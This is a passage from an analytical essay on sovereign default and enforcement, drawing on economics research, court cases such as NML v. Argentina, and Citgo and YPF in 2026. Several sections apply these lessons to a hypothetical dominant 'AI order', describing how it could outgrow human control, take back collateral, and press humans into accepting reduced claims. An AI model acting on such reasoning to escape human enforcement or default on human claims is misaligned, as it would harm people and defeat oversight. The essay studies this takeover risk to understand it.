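Reputations may be short-lived and belong to governments rather than countries. Colombia's record was also less clean than it looked, because it had rescheduled its debts four times in the 1980s, on terms only slightly better for creditors than those of its neighbors. If investors remembered this, they had little reason to reward Colombia, and the case is weak evidence against the view that reputation matters.

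Argentina's record in the 1930s is just as hard to interpret. It kept paying while its neighbors defaulted, and Tomz thinks this improved its reputation. Erika Jorgensen and Jeffrey Sachs found no systematic difference between defaulters and payers when they returned to the market in the 1950s. According to the VoxEU column, neither view is based on a formal test.

### What lenders already know

Fourakis suggests that lenders may learn little from a default that they had not already learned from the government's budget. He compared IMF forecasts for 78 countries between 2010 and 2019 with the price of credit default swaps, which insure investors against default. When a government's deficit turned out 1 percent of GDP larger than forecast, investors raised their estimate of the odds of a later default by about 2 percent, after allowing for the extra debt. Unexpected inflation had a similar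 effect.

These effects are small. The deficit surprise raised the chance of default by 0.06 percentage points for a typical country and by about 0.2 points for the riskiest countries. But the effects suggest that lenders judge a government by more than whether it has missed a payment.

In Fourakis's model, which builds on this evidence, an irresponsible government imitates a responsible one while its debts are low, and lenders can't tell the two apart. As its debts grow, imitation is no longer worthwhile. The government then borrows heavily, and its reputation is ruined before it eventually defaults.

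If Fourakis is right, fear for its reputation does little to stop a government on the brink of default, though it may have kept the government from borrowing even more earlier. In his model, a responsible government borrows about a quarter less than it would if lenders knew it was responsible. He chose the model's settings to reproduce the spreads that Cruces and Trebesch found, so the model offers an explanation of those spreads but no further evidence for them.

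Lenders may also consider who would rescue the debtor next time. Ferry and Shea, in *Crises and Consequences*, studied developing countries between 1970 and 2012, measuring American support by factors such as alliances, arms transfers and visits by leaders. A country with average support had about a 5 percent chance of restructuring its debts in a given year, compared with 8 percent for a country with support one standard deviation above average. Yet among countries that had restructured, the same increase in support was associated with spreads about 1.8 percentage points lower.

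Ferry and Shea's explanation is that American support encourages governments to take risks and reassures lenders that money will be available in the next crisis. Greece is an earlier example of such support. Tomz found that lenders punished other defaulters between 1820 and 1870, but Greece could borrow while in default because England, France and Russia guaranteed its loans.

Ferry and Shea also report that US-backed defaulters return to the bond market sooner, but this result is shaky. Taken literally, their estimate with control variables means one extra point of support makes a new bond about 6,000 times as likely at any given moment. Nine variables are probably too many for a model with only 105 observations.

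### What the records leave out

A government that defaults is often in the middle of a recession, a war or a political crisis, and lenders might avoid it for those reasons even if it had paid. *The Aftermath of Sovereign Debt Crises* points out that recessions are both a cause and a consequence of debt crises. Cruces and Trebesch adjust for growth, debt, credit ratings and political risk, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured factor may explain both large haircuts and high spreads. Such confounding factors tend to make the penalty for default look larger than it is.

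A second problem is that the governments that default tend to be those with the least to lose, which makes the penalty look smaller. Suppose default would save each of ten governments 5 but cost the first 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10. The first four default, at an average cost of 2.5. The other six, for whom default would have cost an average of 7.5, repay. All ten have chosen sensibly, but an economist who studies only the defaulters might conclude that default is cheap and that the governments that repay are foolish.

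The harshest penalties for default may never appear in the data. Most defaulters negotiate and eventually pay more than half of what they owe, so the records mainly show how lenders treat governments that do this. Hardly any rich and stable government has repudiated all its debts without an excuse, so the records can't show how lenders would treat one that did. Soviet Russia had also had a revolution when it repudiated its debts in 1918, and nobody can tell how much of its later isolation was due to the unpaid bonds.

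### Is the penalty large enough?

The penalties that economists have measured in credit markets look too small to explain why governments repay. Suppose a government owes foreigners half a year's national income and imposes a 40 percent haircut, which saves it 20 percent of a year's income. If it then pays 3 percentage points more interest on its remaining debt for two years, the extra interest comes to only 1.8 percent of a year's income.

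Losing access to credit could cost more. In the earlier example of a country whose income swings by 10 percent either way, smoothing out the swings was worth about 0.5 percent of income a year. A government that could not borrow for ten years would therefore lose about 5 percent of a year's income, a quarter of what it saved by defaulting. Most defaulters keep some access to credit, so their loss should be smaller. Access is worth even less if lenders earn several percentage points more than they need to cover defaults, because foreign credit is then an expensive way to smooth income.

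Graf von Luckner and Horn reach a similar conclusion with a standard model of default. When they use their shorter estimates of how long defaulters are shut out of borrowing, governments in the model can sustain hardly any debt and default most of the time. They also include lost output in the model, but assume the losses end as soon as the government can borrow again. If a default hurts the economy for longer, the total penalty could be much larger.

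The arithmetic leaves out some uses of credit. A government may gain more from investing borrowed money than from using it to smooth its income, and a government that can't refinance a large bond when it falls due may have to cut spending within months. The governments that always pay may also be those with the most to lose from defaulting. Still, the gap is wide, and lenders' reactions alone are unlikely to be enough to keep most governments paying.

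### A debtor that is its own backer

The US-backed defaulters are perhaps the closest parallel in these records to an AI order that could finance itself, and lenders seem to have treated them leniently.

The records also suggest that humans would struggle to stay united against an AI order that did want something from them. Professional lenders have organized to protect their interests since the nineteenth century, and even among them somebody has usually been willing to lend to a defaulter within a year.

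Governments rarely repudiate their debts, but this is only mildly reassuring, because most of the debtors in these records expected to need foreigners again. Some of the largest losses came when a revolution or the collapse of a state left new rulers with their predecessors' debts. If AI systems displaced the governments and companies that now owe people money, human claimants might be more like holders of the tsar's bonds in 1918 than lenders to a country in recession. They might fare better if AI systems gradually took over existing institutions, which would still formally owe their old debts.

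## Statistics on trade, output and unrelated relationships after default

Lenders' reactions look too mild to explain why most governments repay, so governments may also fear losses outside the credit market. Economists have looked for these losses in trade, output and foreign investment. All three tend to be weak around a default, but it is hard to tell how much of the weakness the default caused.

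### Whose trade falls

The economist Andrew Rose produced the best-known estimate of how much default reduces trade. He used the records of the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that renegotiates debts, because the records list which governments took part in each deal. According to *Sovereign Defaulters* (Fuentes and Saravia, 2006), Rose found that trade between a debtor and the creditors in its deal was about 8 percent lower each year, for up to 15 years.

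That could be a substantial penalty. Suppose a country's trade with its creditors equals 40 percent of its output, and each dollar of this trade is worth 20 cents more to the country than its next best option. Losing 8 percent of that trade would cost the country 0.64 percent of output a year, or almost 10 percent of a year's output over 15 years. In the earlier example, a government with debts of half a year's income saved 20 percent of a year's income by imposing a 40 percent haircut. The trade loss would cancel about half of that saving.

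But trade might fall without anyone punishing the debtor, because a country in crisis buys less from everybody. *Is it punishment?* (Martinez and Sandleris, 2011) compares trade with creditor countries and trade with other countries to distinguish punishment from this general decline. Suppose a government defaults on debts to France and owes nothing to India. A recession should reduce its trade with both countries, while French sanctions should reduce only its trade with France. If trade falls by 8 percent with France and 6 percent with India, general disruption probably explains 6 points of the French loss, which leaves 2 for sanctions.

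Martinez and Sandleris found that after a default, trade with creditor countries did not fall more than trade with others. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Sandleris 2016) puts the fall in a defaulter's total trade at about 3.2 percent a year for five years, or almost 16 percent in total, with most of the loss in trade with countries that had lent it nothing. They also considered whether the major creditor countries might punish a defaulter together, including those it had paid. If so, trade with all of them should have fallen more than trade with the rest of the world, and it didn't.

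Sandleris found hardly any cases in which a creditor country openly imposed substantial trade sanctions on a defaulter, among 116 defaults on private creditors and 269 on official ones over about thirty years.

The fall in trade after default is one of the firmer results in this literature, but it is weak evidence that creditors punish defaulters. The lack of strong evidence for punishment doesn't refute Bulow and Rogoff's bargaining theory, because in their model creditors rarely need to carry out their threats.

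### Why imports fall more than exports

*Trade Dynamics in Sovereign Debt Crises* (Asonuma, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) examines imports and exports separately. It covers 194 restructurings of debts to private foreign creditors in 76 countries between 1975 and 2019. In 115 of these, the government had stopped paying without its creditors' agreement. In the other 79, it reached a deal without missing payments, or missed them only briefly once talks had begun.

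After governments unilaterally missed payments, imports fell by 10 to 15 percent relative to national output within three years. Output also fell, and if it was 6 percent lower, as Asonuma and others estimated in an earlier study, imports were 15 to 20 percent lower in absolute terms. When governments restructured before missing payments, imports held roughly steady.

Exports, by contrast, changed little at first after missed payments. By the fourth year they were about 11 percent higher relative to output, but the base was so low that the rise came to less than half a percent of output. After pre-emptive deals, exports fell by about 5 percent. This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if creditors were punishing defaulters by seizing or obstructing their exports, because they would have most reason to do so when a country had simply stopped paying.

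A simpler explanation is that the debtor could afford less. Its currency lost value, which made imports more expensive and exports cheaper, and firms that couldn't sell at home tried to sell abroad. The difference between the two kinds of restructuring is less certain than the fall in imports, because it is statistically significant in only one of the two tests Asonuma and colleagues used.

A shortage of credit probably also reduces trade after a default. The economist Robert Zymek found that exports fell most in industries that depend heavily on outside finance. Such a shortage would hurt trade with all partners, whether or not they had lent to the government.

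### Recessions that begin before the default

Sandleris collected growth rates for 76 defaults between 1980 and 2010. On average, they looked like this:

| Years from default | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output (%) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Assuming these economies would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year, their output was about 8 percent below that path by the end of the year after default. More than a third of that shortfall came before the year of default. Faster growth later reduced it to about 5.5 percent after five years.

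Outcomes varied widely around these averages. In five European defaults, output fell by about 10 percent in the year of default, while in nine Caribbean defaults it grew by more than 3 percent. In defaults that coincided with a banking crisis, output fell by 2.7 percent that year, compared with 0.1 percent in other defaults.

Studies that adjust for other influences on growth find smaller losses. Punam Chuhan and Federico Sturzenegger estimated that a default reduces growth by 0.6 percentage points, or by 2.2 points if there is also a banking crisis. Borensztein and Panizza put the loss at 1.2 points a year, using data on up to 83 countries between 1972 and 2000.

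Even these estimates may overstate the effect of default. If output falls from January to September and the government defaults in October, annual data put the slump and the default in the same year, so the default looks like the cause. Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Panizza used quarterly data and found that most of the decline came before the default. They suggest that a default can mark the start of a recovery.

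One interpretation of this is that some other shock, such as a collapse in export prices, caused both the recession and the default. Default itself would then do little harm. The other is that people saw the default coming, moved their money abroad and stopped investing. In that case default is very harmful, but much of the harm occurs before the government has decided anything. Fear of the recession would give a government good reason to avoid getting close to default, but much less reason to keep paying once the recession had arrived.

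Hébert and Schreger addressed this problem by studying American court rulings that raised Argentina's risk of default for reasons largely unrelated to the state of its economy. Argentine exporters suffered more than one would expect. This is better evidence of causation than most cross-country studies offer, although it comes from one country.

### Negotiated and confrontational defaults

The loss of output after a default seems to depend heavily on how the government defaults. The earlier study by Asonuma and others put the loss at 6 percent after missed payments, but found only a limited loss when governments had negotiated in advance. Christoph Trebesch and Michael Zabel instead distinguished "hard" defaults, in which the government imposes a large haircut and treats its creditors coercively, from softer ones, and found that hard defaults go with long-lasting declines in output.

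Lost output is the only measured cost of default that looks large enough to explain repayment. If output stayed 6 percent below trend for five years, the country would lose 30 percent of a year's output, more than the 20 percent its government saved in the earlier example. But if half of that loss would have happened anyway, default cost the country only 15 percent, which is less than the government saved.

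A government in deeper trouble is also more likely to run out of money before it can negotiate, and to demand a larger haircut when it negotiates. In Grey Gordon and Pablo Guerron-Quintana's model, bigger shocks to growth go with hard defaults. On that account, the severity of the crisis determines how the government behaves, rather than the reverse.

Asonuma and colleagues try to correct for this in their work on trade. They estimate how likely each country was to restructure in a given year, based on its circumstances, then give more weight to the restructurings that were hardest to predict. The correction works only for circumstances they could measure, such as growth, inflation and banking crises, so it would not account for a government's private knowledge that worse was coming.

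Ordinary people bear much of the loss from default. When a country missed payments, its imports of primary commodities fell mainly in consumption goods, which include food, and in industrial materials. Among manufactured imports, industrial materials and machinery fell most, which means less investment. But repayment can hurt the same people. Sandleris notes that governments have cut pensions and public wages to avoid default, so the welfare loss from defaulting is only the harm it does beyond what repaying would have done.

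### Firms from countries that had lent nothing

In Cole and Kehoe's theory, a government repays its lenders partly to keep the trust of its other partners. A test of this has to separate trade lost because partners trust a defaulter less from trade lost because the defaulter is poorer. Comparing the defaulter's trade with creditor countries to its trade with other countries doesn't separate them, because either cause would reduce its trade with everyone.

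Foreign direct investment, in which a company buys or builds a business abroad, is a better test than trade of whether default harms unrelated relationships. An importer's order depends mostly on what it can afford, but a company that builds a factory exposes its property to the local government's power for years. Fuentes and Saravia combined the Paris Club's records with data on investment between pairs of countries from 1980 to 2003. They controlled for growth, inflation, balance-of-payments crises, IMF programs and the quality of the debtor's institutions, among other things.

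An estimate that treats all source countries alike shows that investment from each fell by about 0.05 percent of the debtor's output in the year of a restructuring, compared with an average flow of 0.07 percent. Separate estimates for creditor and other countries show that the fall came entirely from creditor countries, whose investment dropped by about 0.07 percent of the debtor's output. Investment from other countries didn't fall and may have risen, which Sandleris calls puzzling.

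Fuentes and Saravia interpret this as punishment by creditors. But they also quote a 2006 Argentine newspaper report in which diplomats complained that their countries' firms could not insure investments in Argentina while its Paris Club debts went unpaid. Governments often provide such insurance, and Argentina owed money to these diplomats' governments. Investment could therefore have fallen even if no firm had lost trust in Argentina. The size of the debt also made little difference, which is odd if creditors were punishing larger defaults more severely.

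Either way, the result counts against the idea that default damages a country's general reputation. A default is public, so a Swedish manufacturer should learn as much from an unpaid French loan as from an unpaid Swedish one. The result also counts against Sandleris's own theory that default reduces investment in a country by revealing bad news that only the government knew, since investors everywhere should react to such news.

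Sandleris gives the example of Brazil in 2002. Before the election of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, investors worried about how his party would treat property and business, and the stock market lost a third of its value between January and October. Lula then tightened the budget to keep paying Brazil's debts, which Sandleris thinks was partly a way of reassuring investors. That account of Lula's motives is plausible, but the example can't show how much investment Brazil would have lost by defaulting, because Brazil didn't default.

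The results for trade and investment conflict. Both studies separate creditor countries from others, but trade fell mainly with countries that had lent nothing, while investment fell only from countries that had lent. Insurance might explain some of the difference, since firms may need it more for a factory than for a shipment, but nobody seems to have settled the question. The investment result is also weak evidence about defaults on bonds, because Paris Club loans come from governments, which can withdraw their insurance when they aren't paid, and bondholders such as pension funds can't do that.

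Fuentes and Saravia also tested whether defaulters lose the chance to invest abroad. Bulow and Rogoff's theorem assumes that a defaulter can save in other countries, and Mark Wright replied that banks might refuse its deposits. Fuentes and Saravia found no sign of exclusion, and defaulters' investment in creditor countries seems to have risen. But their data contain few investments by poorer countries, and banks might refuse a government's deposits even if its companies could still buy factories abroad.

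The best evidence of harm to unrelated relationships comes from loans to private firms. Carlos Arteta and Galina Hale adjusted for economic conditions and found that foreign credit to firms in a defaulting country fell more than 20 percent below its usual level while the government renegotiated its debt, and stayed low for over two years after the deal. The firms themselves need not have missed a payment. Voluntary debt swaps and buybacks had no such effect.

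This could be a loss of trust, but perhaps a narrow one. A government short of foreign currency may stop local firms from sending money abroad, so those firms' lenders have good reason to worry about the same trouble that led to the default. They needn't think the government is dishonest in general. This fits Downs and Jones's view that a breach alarms partners whose own claims are at risk from the same cause.

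Alliances, treaties and aid would make a cleaner test because they depend less on what the debtor can afford to buy. Sandleris's review covers trade, investment and credit, but reports no tests using alliances, treaties or aid. The closest evidence is Ferry and Shea's finding that US-backed defaulters paid lower spreads. This is hard to reconcile with a powerful ally treating default as a betrayal, but it doesn't show whether American support fell after a default.

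### Predicting who defaults

Eberhardt (2021), in *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, starts from the other end and asks which governments default in the first place. If fear of some penalty keeps governments paying, those most exposed to it should default least. His main estimates cover 141 debt crises in 102 developing countries between 1970 and 2015, and compare four explanations:

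- **Reputation**, measured by the share of years since 1950 that a country had spent in default and the time since its last default.
- **Punishment**, measured by how costly a country's trade is compared with other countries', on the assumption that a country with high trade costs has more to fear from reprisals.
- **Domestic politics**, measured by how democratic the regime is and how long it has lasted.
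- **Spillovers**, measured by defaults and economic conditions in other countries.

Measures of reputation and spillovers predicted crises best. Measures of politics gave weak and unstable results, and measures of punishment were not statistically significant in the main estimates.

"Spillovers" here run from one country to another. Argentina's default, for example, might make Brazil's more likely because the two share lenders, or because both expect better terms if they renegotiate at the same time. Cole and Kehoe's theory is about one government's own relationships, so Eberhardt's result is no evidence for it. In the simpler version of his analysis, a typical increase in the number of defaults elsewhere (one standard deviation) raised a country's risk of a crisis in a given year by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average risk of about 6 percent. If some governments default because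 others have, defaulting may do a government less harm when others are in default too.

Countries that had spent more time in default were less likely to have another crisis, which Eberhardt attributes to the discipline of a bad reputation. Part of this result may be an artifact of his method, which largely compares each country with itself at other times. If a country defaults only once, in 1982, that default happens while its record is still clean, and its record is bad in the years afterwards. The estimates would then link bad records with fewer crises even if no government cared about its reputation. A country that has recently defaulted may also have smaller debts and fewer lenders, which would make another crisis less likely.

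The lack of a measured punishment effect isn't strong evidence either, because trade costs are only an indirect measure of what a government fears from its creditors. Eberhardt acknowledges that the result may reflect how hard threats are to observe. About two thirds of the crises in his full data set are exceptionally large IMF loans rather than defaults, and a theory of why governments repay may not explain why they ask the IMF for help.

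Eberhardt's weak results for politics contrast with the electoral losses of politicians in office. He cites Borensztein and Panizza's count of 19 defaults between 1980 and 2003 with election results from before and after. The ruling parties lost votes in 18 of them, and the median loss was about half of their previous share. Some voters were surely angry about the recession rather than the default. Still, a finance minister who expects to be blamed for both has reason to put off default as long as possible, even when the country would do better to default sooner.

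### A debtor that trades little with its creditors

Even on Rose's estimate, trade would give a dominant AI order little reason to honor human claims. Humans can't sell more than they produce. Suppose the AI order bought a tenth of today's world output from them each year and gained 20 cents on each dollar, as in the earlier example. An 8 percent fall in those purchases would cost it 0.16 percent of today's world output a year, however rich it was. Over 15 years it would lose 2.4 percent of one year's output, far less than the value of the shares, bonds, land and pensions that people now own, which are worth several years' output.

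Most of the other losses in these statistics come from weaknesses that an AI order might not have. Governments in default run short of foreign currency, their banks fail, and they lose voters' support. If trade with uninvolved countries falls because the debtor is poorer, it shouldn't fall when default leaves the debtor richer. An AI order that refused to pay humans what it owed them would be as good a customer for other AIs as before.

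The investment data suggest that AIs without claims of their own might go on dealing with an AI order that defaulted on human claims, as firms from uninvolved countries did with defaulting governments. Foreign credit to private firms fell after defaults, which is a more hopeful precedent, but those lenders may have feared for their own money, and other AIs might have no such fear.

The difference between hard and negotiated defaults could work against humans. If the damage from default comes from confrontation, an AI order that wanted to limit the damage would avoid missing payments and would ask human claimants to accept smaller ones. A government's creditors can refuse such an offer and go to court. Humans facing a dominant AI order would probably have to agree, and the result would look like a voluntary restructuring.

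## Courts, seizures and gunboats: what direct enforcement has achieved

Courts have some power to enforce a government's debts. Since the United States and Britain narrowed sovereign immunity in the 1970s, creditors have often sued defaulting governments, and some have collected in full. They have rarely done so by seizing property. They have had more success blocking payments and bond sales that pass through New York or London. Before 1914, when courts offered no help, a few creditors had the backing of warships.

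### Lawsuits since 1976

In *Sovereign defaults in court*, Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018) found 158 disputes in which banks, funds and other institutions sued a total of 34 defaulting governments in American or British courts between 1976 and 2010. They counted all of one creditor's suits against one government as a single dispute. Argentina accounted for 50 of the disputes. Creditors sued in about 5 percent of restructurings in the 1980s and in 30 to 50 percent after 2000.

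Much of the growth came from distressed-debt funds, which buy defaulted debt cheaply, refuse the restructuring and sue for the full amount. These funds risk recovering nothing, but one that pays 30 cents on the dollar and collects the whole dollar after 7.8 years, the average length of a case in the 2000s, earns almost 17 percent a year before legal costs.

The outcome is known for 109 of the disputes. Creditors settled 85 out of court, won full payment in 10 and failed in 14. Settlement terms are usually secret, so nobody knows how much creditors recover on average. The sums in dispute were mostly small, averaging 1.8 percent of the debt restructured.

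Creditors have tried to seize presidential airplanes, an Argentine navy ship and a touring exhibition of Argentine dinosaur fossils. Courts rejected most of these attempts, partly because American law generally allows seizure only of property that a government uses commercially. But even a failed attempt can be a nuisance, and some attempts have done far more damage than the debt was worth. In the Republic of Congo, creditors with claims of less than $500 million blocked the country's entire oil exports for years.

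Lawsuits also seem to keep governments out of the bond market. Governments with no recent default sold a foreign bond in about 14 percent of years. When creditors were trying to seize a government's assets, the figure was 1.4 percent, or 2 years out of 140. Lenders have good reason to stay away, because a creditor with a court judgment may seize the new money as it passes through a New York bank. This may help explain why defaulters take so much longer to return to the bond market than to get a bank loan.

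If a political crisis had caused both the lawsuits and the lack of lending, companies in the same country should also have had trouble borrowing abroad, but Schumacher and colleagues found no sign that they did. Governments also turned to their domestic markets, which suggests that they still wanted to borrow. Lenders might have been reacting to the conduct that provoked the lawsuits rather than the lawsuits themselves, but individual cases suggest that the legal threat mattered. In 1997 Panama was about to sell a bond when the hedge fund Elliott, which had sued over $28.8 million of old debt, threatened to seize the proceeds. Panama settled within weeks for a reported $71 million.

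### How NML blocked Argentina's payments

Elliott found a more powerful method in Peru. Many government bonds contain a *pari passu* clause, in which the government promises to rank the bond equally with its other debts. Elliott argued that Peru therefore could not pay the creditors who had accepted its restructuring while paying Elliott nothing. In September 2000 it used this argument to stop an interest payment on its way through Euroclear, a Belgian settlement firm. Peru paid Elliott about $58 million rather than default on all its restructured bonds.

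Elliott's subsidiary NML Capital then used the clause against Argentina:

1. Argentina defaulted on more than $100 billion of debt in 2001. By the end of 2010, it had persuaded the holders of over 90 percent of this debt to swap it for new bonds on worse terms. NML held old bonds under New York law, refused both swaps and sued for full payment.
2. In December 2011 Thomas Griesa, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Argentina was breaking the equal-ranking clause by paying the new bondholders and not NML.
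3. He then required payment in proportion. If Argentina paid the new bondholders everything due to them, it also had to pay NML and its fellow plaintiffs everything due to them. For the new bonds, that meant one installment of interest. The old bonds were entirely overdue, so for NML it meant the whole debt.
4. Griesa could not make Argentina obey, so he also bound the banks that handled its payments. They could not pass money to the new bondholders unless Argentina paid the plaintiffs too.
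5. The Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal on June 16, 2014. Argentina sent the next interest payment to Bank of New York Mellon anyway, and the bank did not forward it. By the end of July, Argentina was in default on bonds that it had tried to pay.

The plaintiffs were owed only about $1.5 billion, but other holdouts would have demanded the same terms, bringing the total to about $15 billion. Argentina also pointed to a clause entitling the new bondholders to any better offer it voluntarily made to the holdouts before the end of 2014. That excuse is only partly convincing, because the clause expired without any reported progress in the talks.

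In early 2015, Argentina tried to sell $2 billion of bonds in London under its own law, but the sale collapsed after Griesa ordered Deutsche Bank and JP Morgan to appear in court. A newly elected government settled in 2016, reportedly for about 75 percent of what the courts had awarded the main holdouts, and soon sold $16.5 billion of new bonds. The court orders had stopped Argentina from paying its other creditors while ignoring NML, but NML still had to wait for a government that was willing to settle.

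### What the rulings cost Argentine firms

Hébert and Schreger used these rulings to separate the harm that default causes from the harm caused by the recessions that usually come with it. The American judges were interpreting a bond contract, and they knew nothing about Argentina's economy that investors didn't. If Argentine shares fell when a ruling raised the chance of default, the most likely reason was that investors expected default to hurt the firms.

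Hébert and Schreger studied 15 rulings between January 2011 and July 2014. They used the price of credit default swaps to estimate the chance of default within five years, and compared it with the share prices of Argentine firms traded in the United States. In the hour around the Supreme Court's announcement, the estimated chance of default rose by 9.8 percentage points and an index of Argentine shares fell by 6 percent.

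Other news might also have moved prices on the days of rulings. To allow for this, they compared two-day periods around rulings with 386 other two-day periods. They assumed that both contained the usual mix of economic news, and that the rulings added an extra disturbance to default risk. The effect of default risk on shares is then

effect = (cov_R − cov_N)/(var_R − var_N)

where cov is the covariance between changes in default risk and share returns, var is the variance of changes in default risk, and R and N stand for periods with and without a ruling. Their summary figures give (−15.27 + 2.21)/(5.06² − 1.79²), or about −0.58. A rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of default therefore lowered share values by about 5.8 percent. After adjusting for world markets, they put the fall at 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3.6 to 8.9 percent.

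Between 2011 and Argentina's default, the estimated chance of default rose from about 40 to 100 percent, which implies that share values fell by about 30 percent. For all listed Argentine firms, that is a loss of about $16.7 billion, more than the estimated $12.5 billion cost of settling with every holdout. The losses probably didn't come from fear of seizure, because creditors couldn't seize these firms' assets, and most of the firms in the main sample had kept borrowing abroad while the government could not.

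Foreign-owned firms lost more than their usual sensitivity to the market would predict. This fits Cole and Kehoe's theory that a default makes foreigners expect worse treatment in other matters. The evidence is modest, though, because it comes from nine firms, and studies of foreign investment after defaults suggest the opposite.

The study is also an imperfect measure of what default costs. Share prices reflect what investors expected, and swap prices can overstate the chance of default if investors demand extra pay for bearing the risk. The rulings might also have hurt firms other than by making default more likely, for instance by changing the ruling party's prospects. Argentina was also an unusual defaulter, since it was already shut out of foreign bond markets and could afford to pay.

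Argentina did not settle, even though settling would have saved shareholders more than it cost the government, if the estimate is right. But the government didn't bear those losses, and many of the shareholders were foreign. A cost to the economy motivates a government to repay only if its leaders care about the people who bear that cost.

### Citgo and YPF in 2026

Venezuela's creditors had an unusually large asset to seize in Citgo, an American refiner owned by the state oil company, PDVSA. A Delaware court has approved the sale of Citgo's parent company for $5.9 billion to pay those creditors. In January 2026, after President Nicolás Maduro was removed and arrested, Elliott's affiliate Amber Energy looked ready to complete the purchase, according to *Paul Singer's Elliott positioned to win Venezuela's forced sale of Citgo Petroleum* (Blum, 2026).

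By early December the sale still had not gone through. Venezuela has appealed, but in October the judges seemed unconvinced that an appearance of bias should overturn the sale (Law360, *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*). The mining company Gold Reserve wants the court to reopen the auction because Citgo's business has recovered and there is now a bid of $12.13 billion (Mann, 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*).

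The US government can also delay enforcement, even for creditors with valid collateral on American soil. Farnetano (2026), in *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*, reports that the Treasury has held off a seizure of Citgo until December 18, 2026. The creditors most directly affected hold PDVSA bonds backed by a controlling stake in Citgo's holding company. An American appeals court upheld those bonds in October, according to Varela, in *Tribunal de apelaciones de EEUU confirma la validez de los bonos PDVSA*.

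Governments have overruled creditors in this way before. In the 1980s an American court ruled for Allied Bank against Costa Rica, and the US government pressed the bank to accept the same terms as the other creditors. Britain passed a law in 2010 against suing poor countries that receive debt relief.

The YPF case concerns shares rather than debt. Argentina expropriated 51 percent of YPF, an oil company, in 2012. Burford Capital, which finances lawsuits, acquired the claims of two former minority shareholders, and in 2023 Judge Loretta Preska in New York awarded them $16.1 billion. With interest, the award grew to more than $18 billion, the largest judgment an American court had imposed on a country.

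On March 27, 2026, an appeals court threw out the award, two to one. According to MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026), the majority held that Argentine expropriation law rules out such claims and that a company's bylaws are not a contract that can support such damages. The court also canceled an order to hand over Argentina's YPF shares. Preska closed the case in October. Burford has started arbitration at a World Bank tribunal and petitioned the US Supreme Court, which accepts only about 1 percent of petitions. In early December, Argentina asked the Supreme Court to reject the petition (iProfesional's *Juicio por YPF* (2026)).

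The shareholders had a foreign court with real power over Argentina, and they lost largely because it applied Argentina's own law.

### Gunboats and customs revenue

In *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005) studied the harshest measures that creditors' governments took against defaulters between 1870 and 1913. Some governments sent gunboats, while others imposed what Mitchener and Weidenmier call fiscal house arrest, in which foreigners took control of a defaulter's finances, for instance by collecting its customs duties.

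They found that these measures worked. The estimated risk of default on new bonds fell by more than 60 percent, spreads fell by about 8 percentage points, and the debtors spent almost no further time in default. Countries that gave up control of their finances for long periods could again borrow large amounts. A defaulter had more than a 30 percent chance of suffering one of these measures, which was high enough to worry a government.

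Some of the improvement would probably have followed any settlement, since spreads are highest while a government isn't paying. Control of revenue is also a more plausible explanation than gunboats, because a foreign official who collects the customs duties can pay bondholders before the government receives the money, so lenders don't have to rely on the government to pay them.

Tomz (2007), in *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt*, concludes that creditors have not relied on military threats or trade sanctions to make governments pay. Drawing on archives and data about military disputes, he argues that when powerful states did send warships to a defaulter, unpaid bonds were rarely the reason. When Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902, for example, they were also angry about injuries to their citizens and damage to their property.

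The two views conflict less than they seem to. Mitchener and Weidenmier mainly show what happened after force, and Tomz asks why states used it. The threat of force gives a debtor a reason to repay only if paying would prevent the attack. Fear of a blockade was therefore a reason for Venezuela to pay its bondholders if paying would have kept the warships away, whatever else the Europeans wanted. Schumacher and colleagues' summary of the history favors Tomz on how often force was available. Bondholders frequently asked their governments to intervene, mostly without success, apart from a few prominent cases after 1880.

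Force also seems to have supported only small debts. In the American Civil War, the Confederacy sold bonds in England, largely to settle overdue bills with gun makers who had cut off its credit. It was still paying on them in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell, presumably because it still needed guns. But the bonds covered less than 2 percent of its spending. Weidenmier (2004), in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, concludes that threats of this kind can explain only a small amount of lending.

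In 1907 an international convention at The Hague adopted the principle that states should not use their militaries to collect debts, as Hinrichsen recounts in *When Nations Can't Default*.

### What an AI order would have to leave within reach

Enforcement has worked where a stronger party controlled something the debtor needed. Peru and Argentina needed to use banks in New York and Belgium to pay their other creditors. Venezuela's Citgo refineries are in the United States. Before 1914, warships could reach a debtor's ports and foreign officials could run its customs houses. Creditors seem to choose their targets accordingly. *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2015) found that creditors are more likely to sue countries with open economies and little legal capacity.

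For AI systems, the nearest equivalents are the data centers, power stations and chip factories they depend on, and the banks and network operators they deal through. While humans control these, a court could do to an AI system roughly what Griesa did to Argentina. For instance, it could order a power company to cut off any AI operator that stopped paying pensions. But Griesa's order worked because Bank of New York Mellon had to obey a New York judge. If AI systems ran the power company and humans couldn't coerce them, the court couldn't enforce its order.

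A debtor can also move out of its creditors' reach. When creditors were trying to seize a government's assets abroad, the share of its bonds that it sold at home rose from about 20 to 85 percent. An AI order might do this just by growing. Suppose humans initially controlled half its assets and the other half doubled every year. After 7.8 years, the length of an average lawsuit in the 2000s, humans would control less than half a percent of the total. That share might still be worth a great deal to humans, but the AI order could lose it without much harm.

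Humans could ask for collateral early on, as PDVSA's bondholders did. But collateral only helps if the debtor can't take it back, and an AI order that humans couldn't coerce could probably do so. The YPF case suggests a further problem for people whose claims are shares or land. Even if some court could still enforce judgments against an AI order, it might have to apply property law that the order had written.

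The remaining possibility is a powerful ally. Navies occasionally backed bondholders, and a second AI order about as strong as the first might back humans. It would probably help only when that served its own interests, and it might prefer to make a deal with the first.

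## Case histories: debtors stronger than the people they owed

Some debtors have been beyond the reach of both courts and navies. They generally kept paying creditors who could still help them and stopped paying those who couldn't, though there are exceptions in both groups.

### Jewish lenders in medieval England

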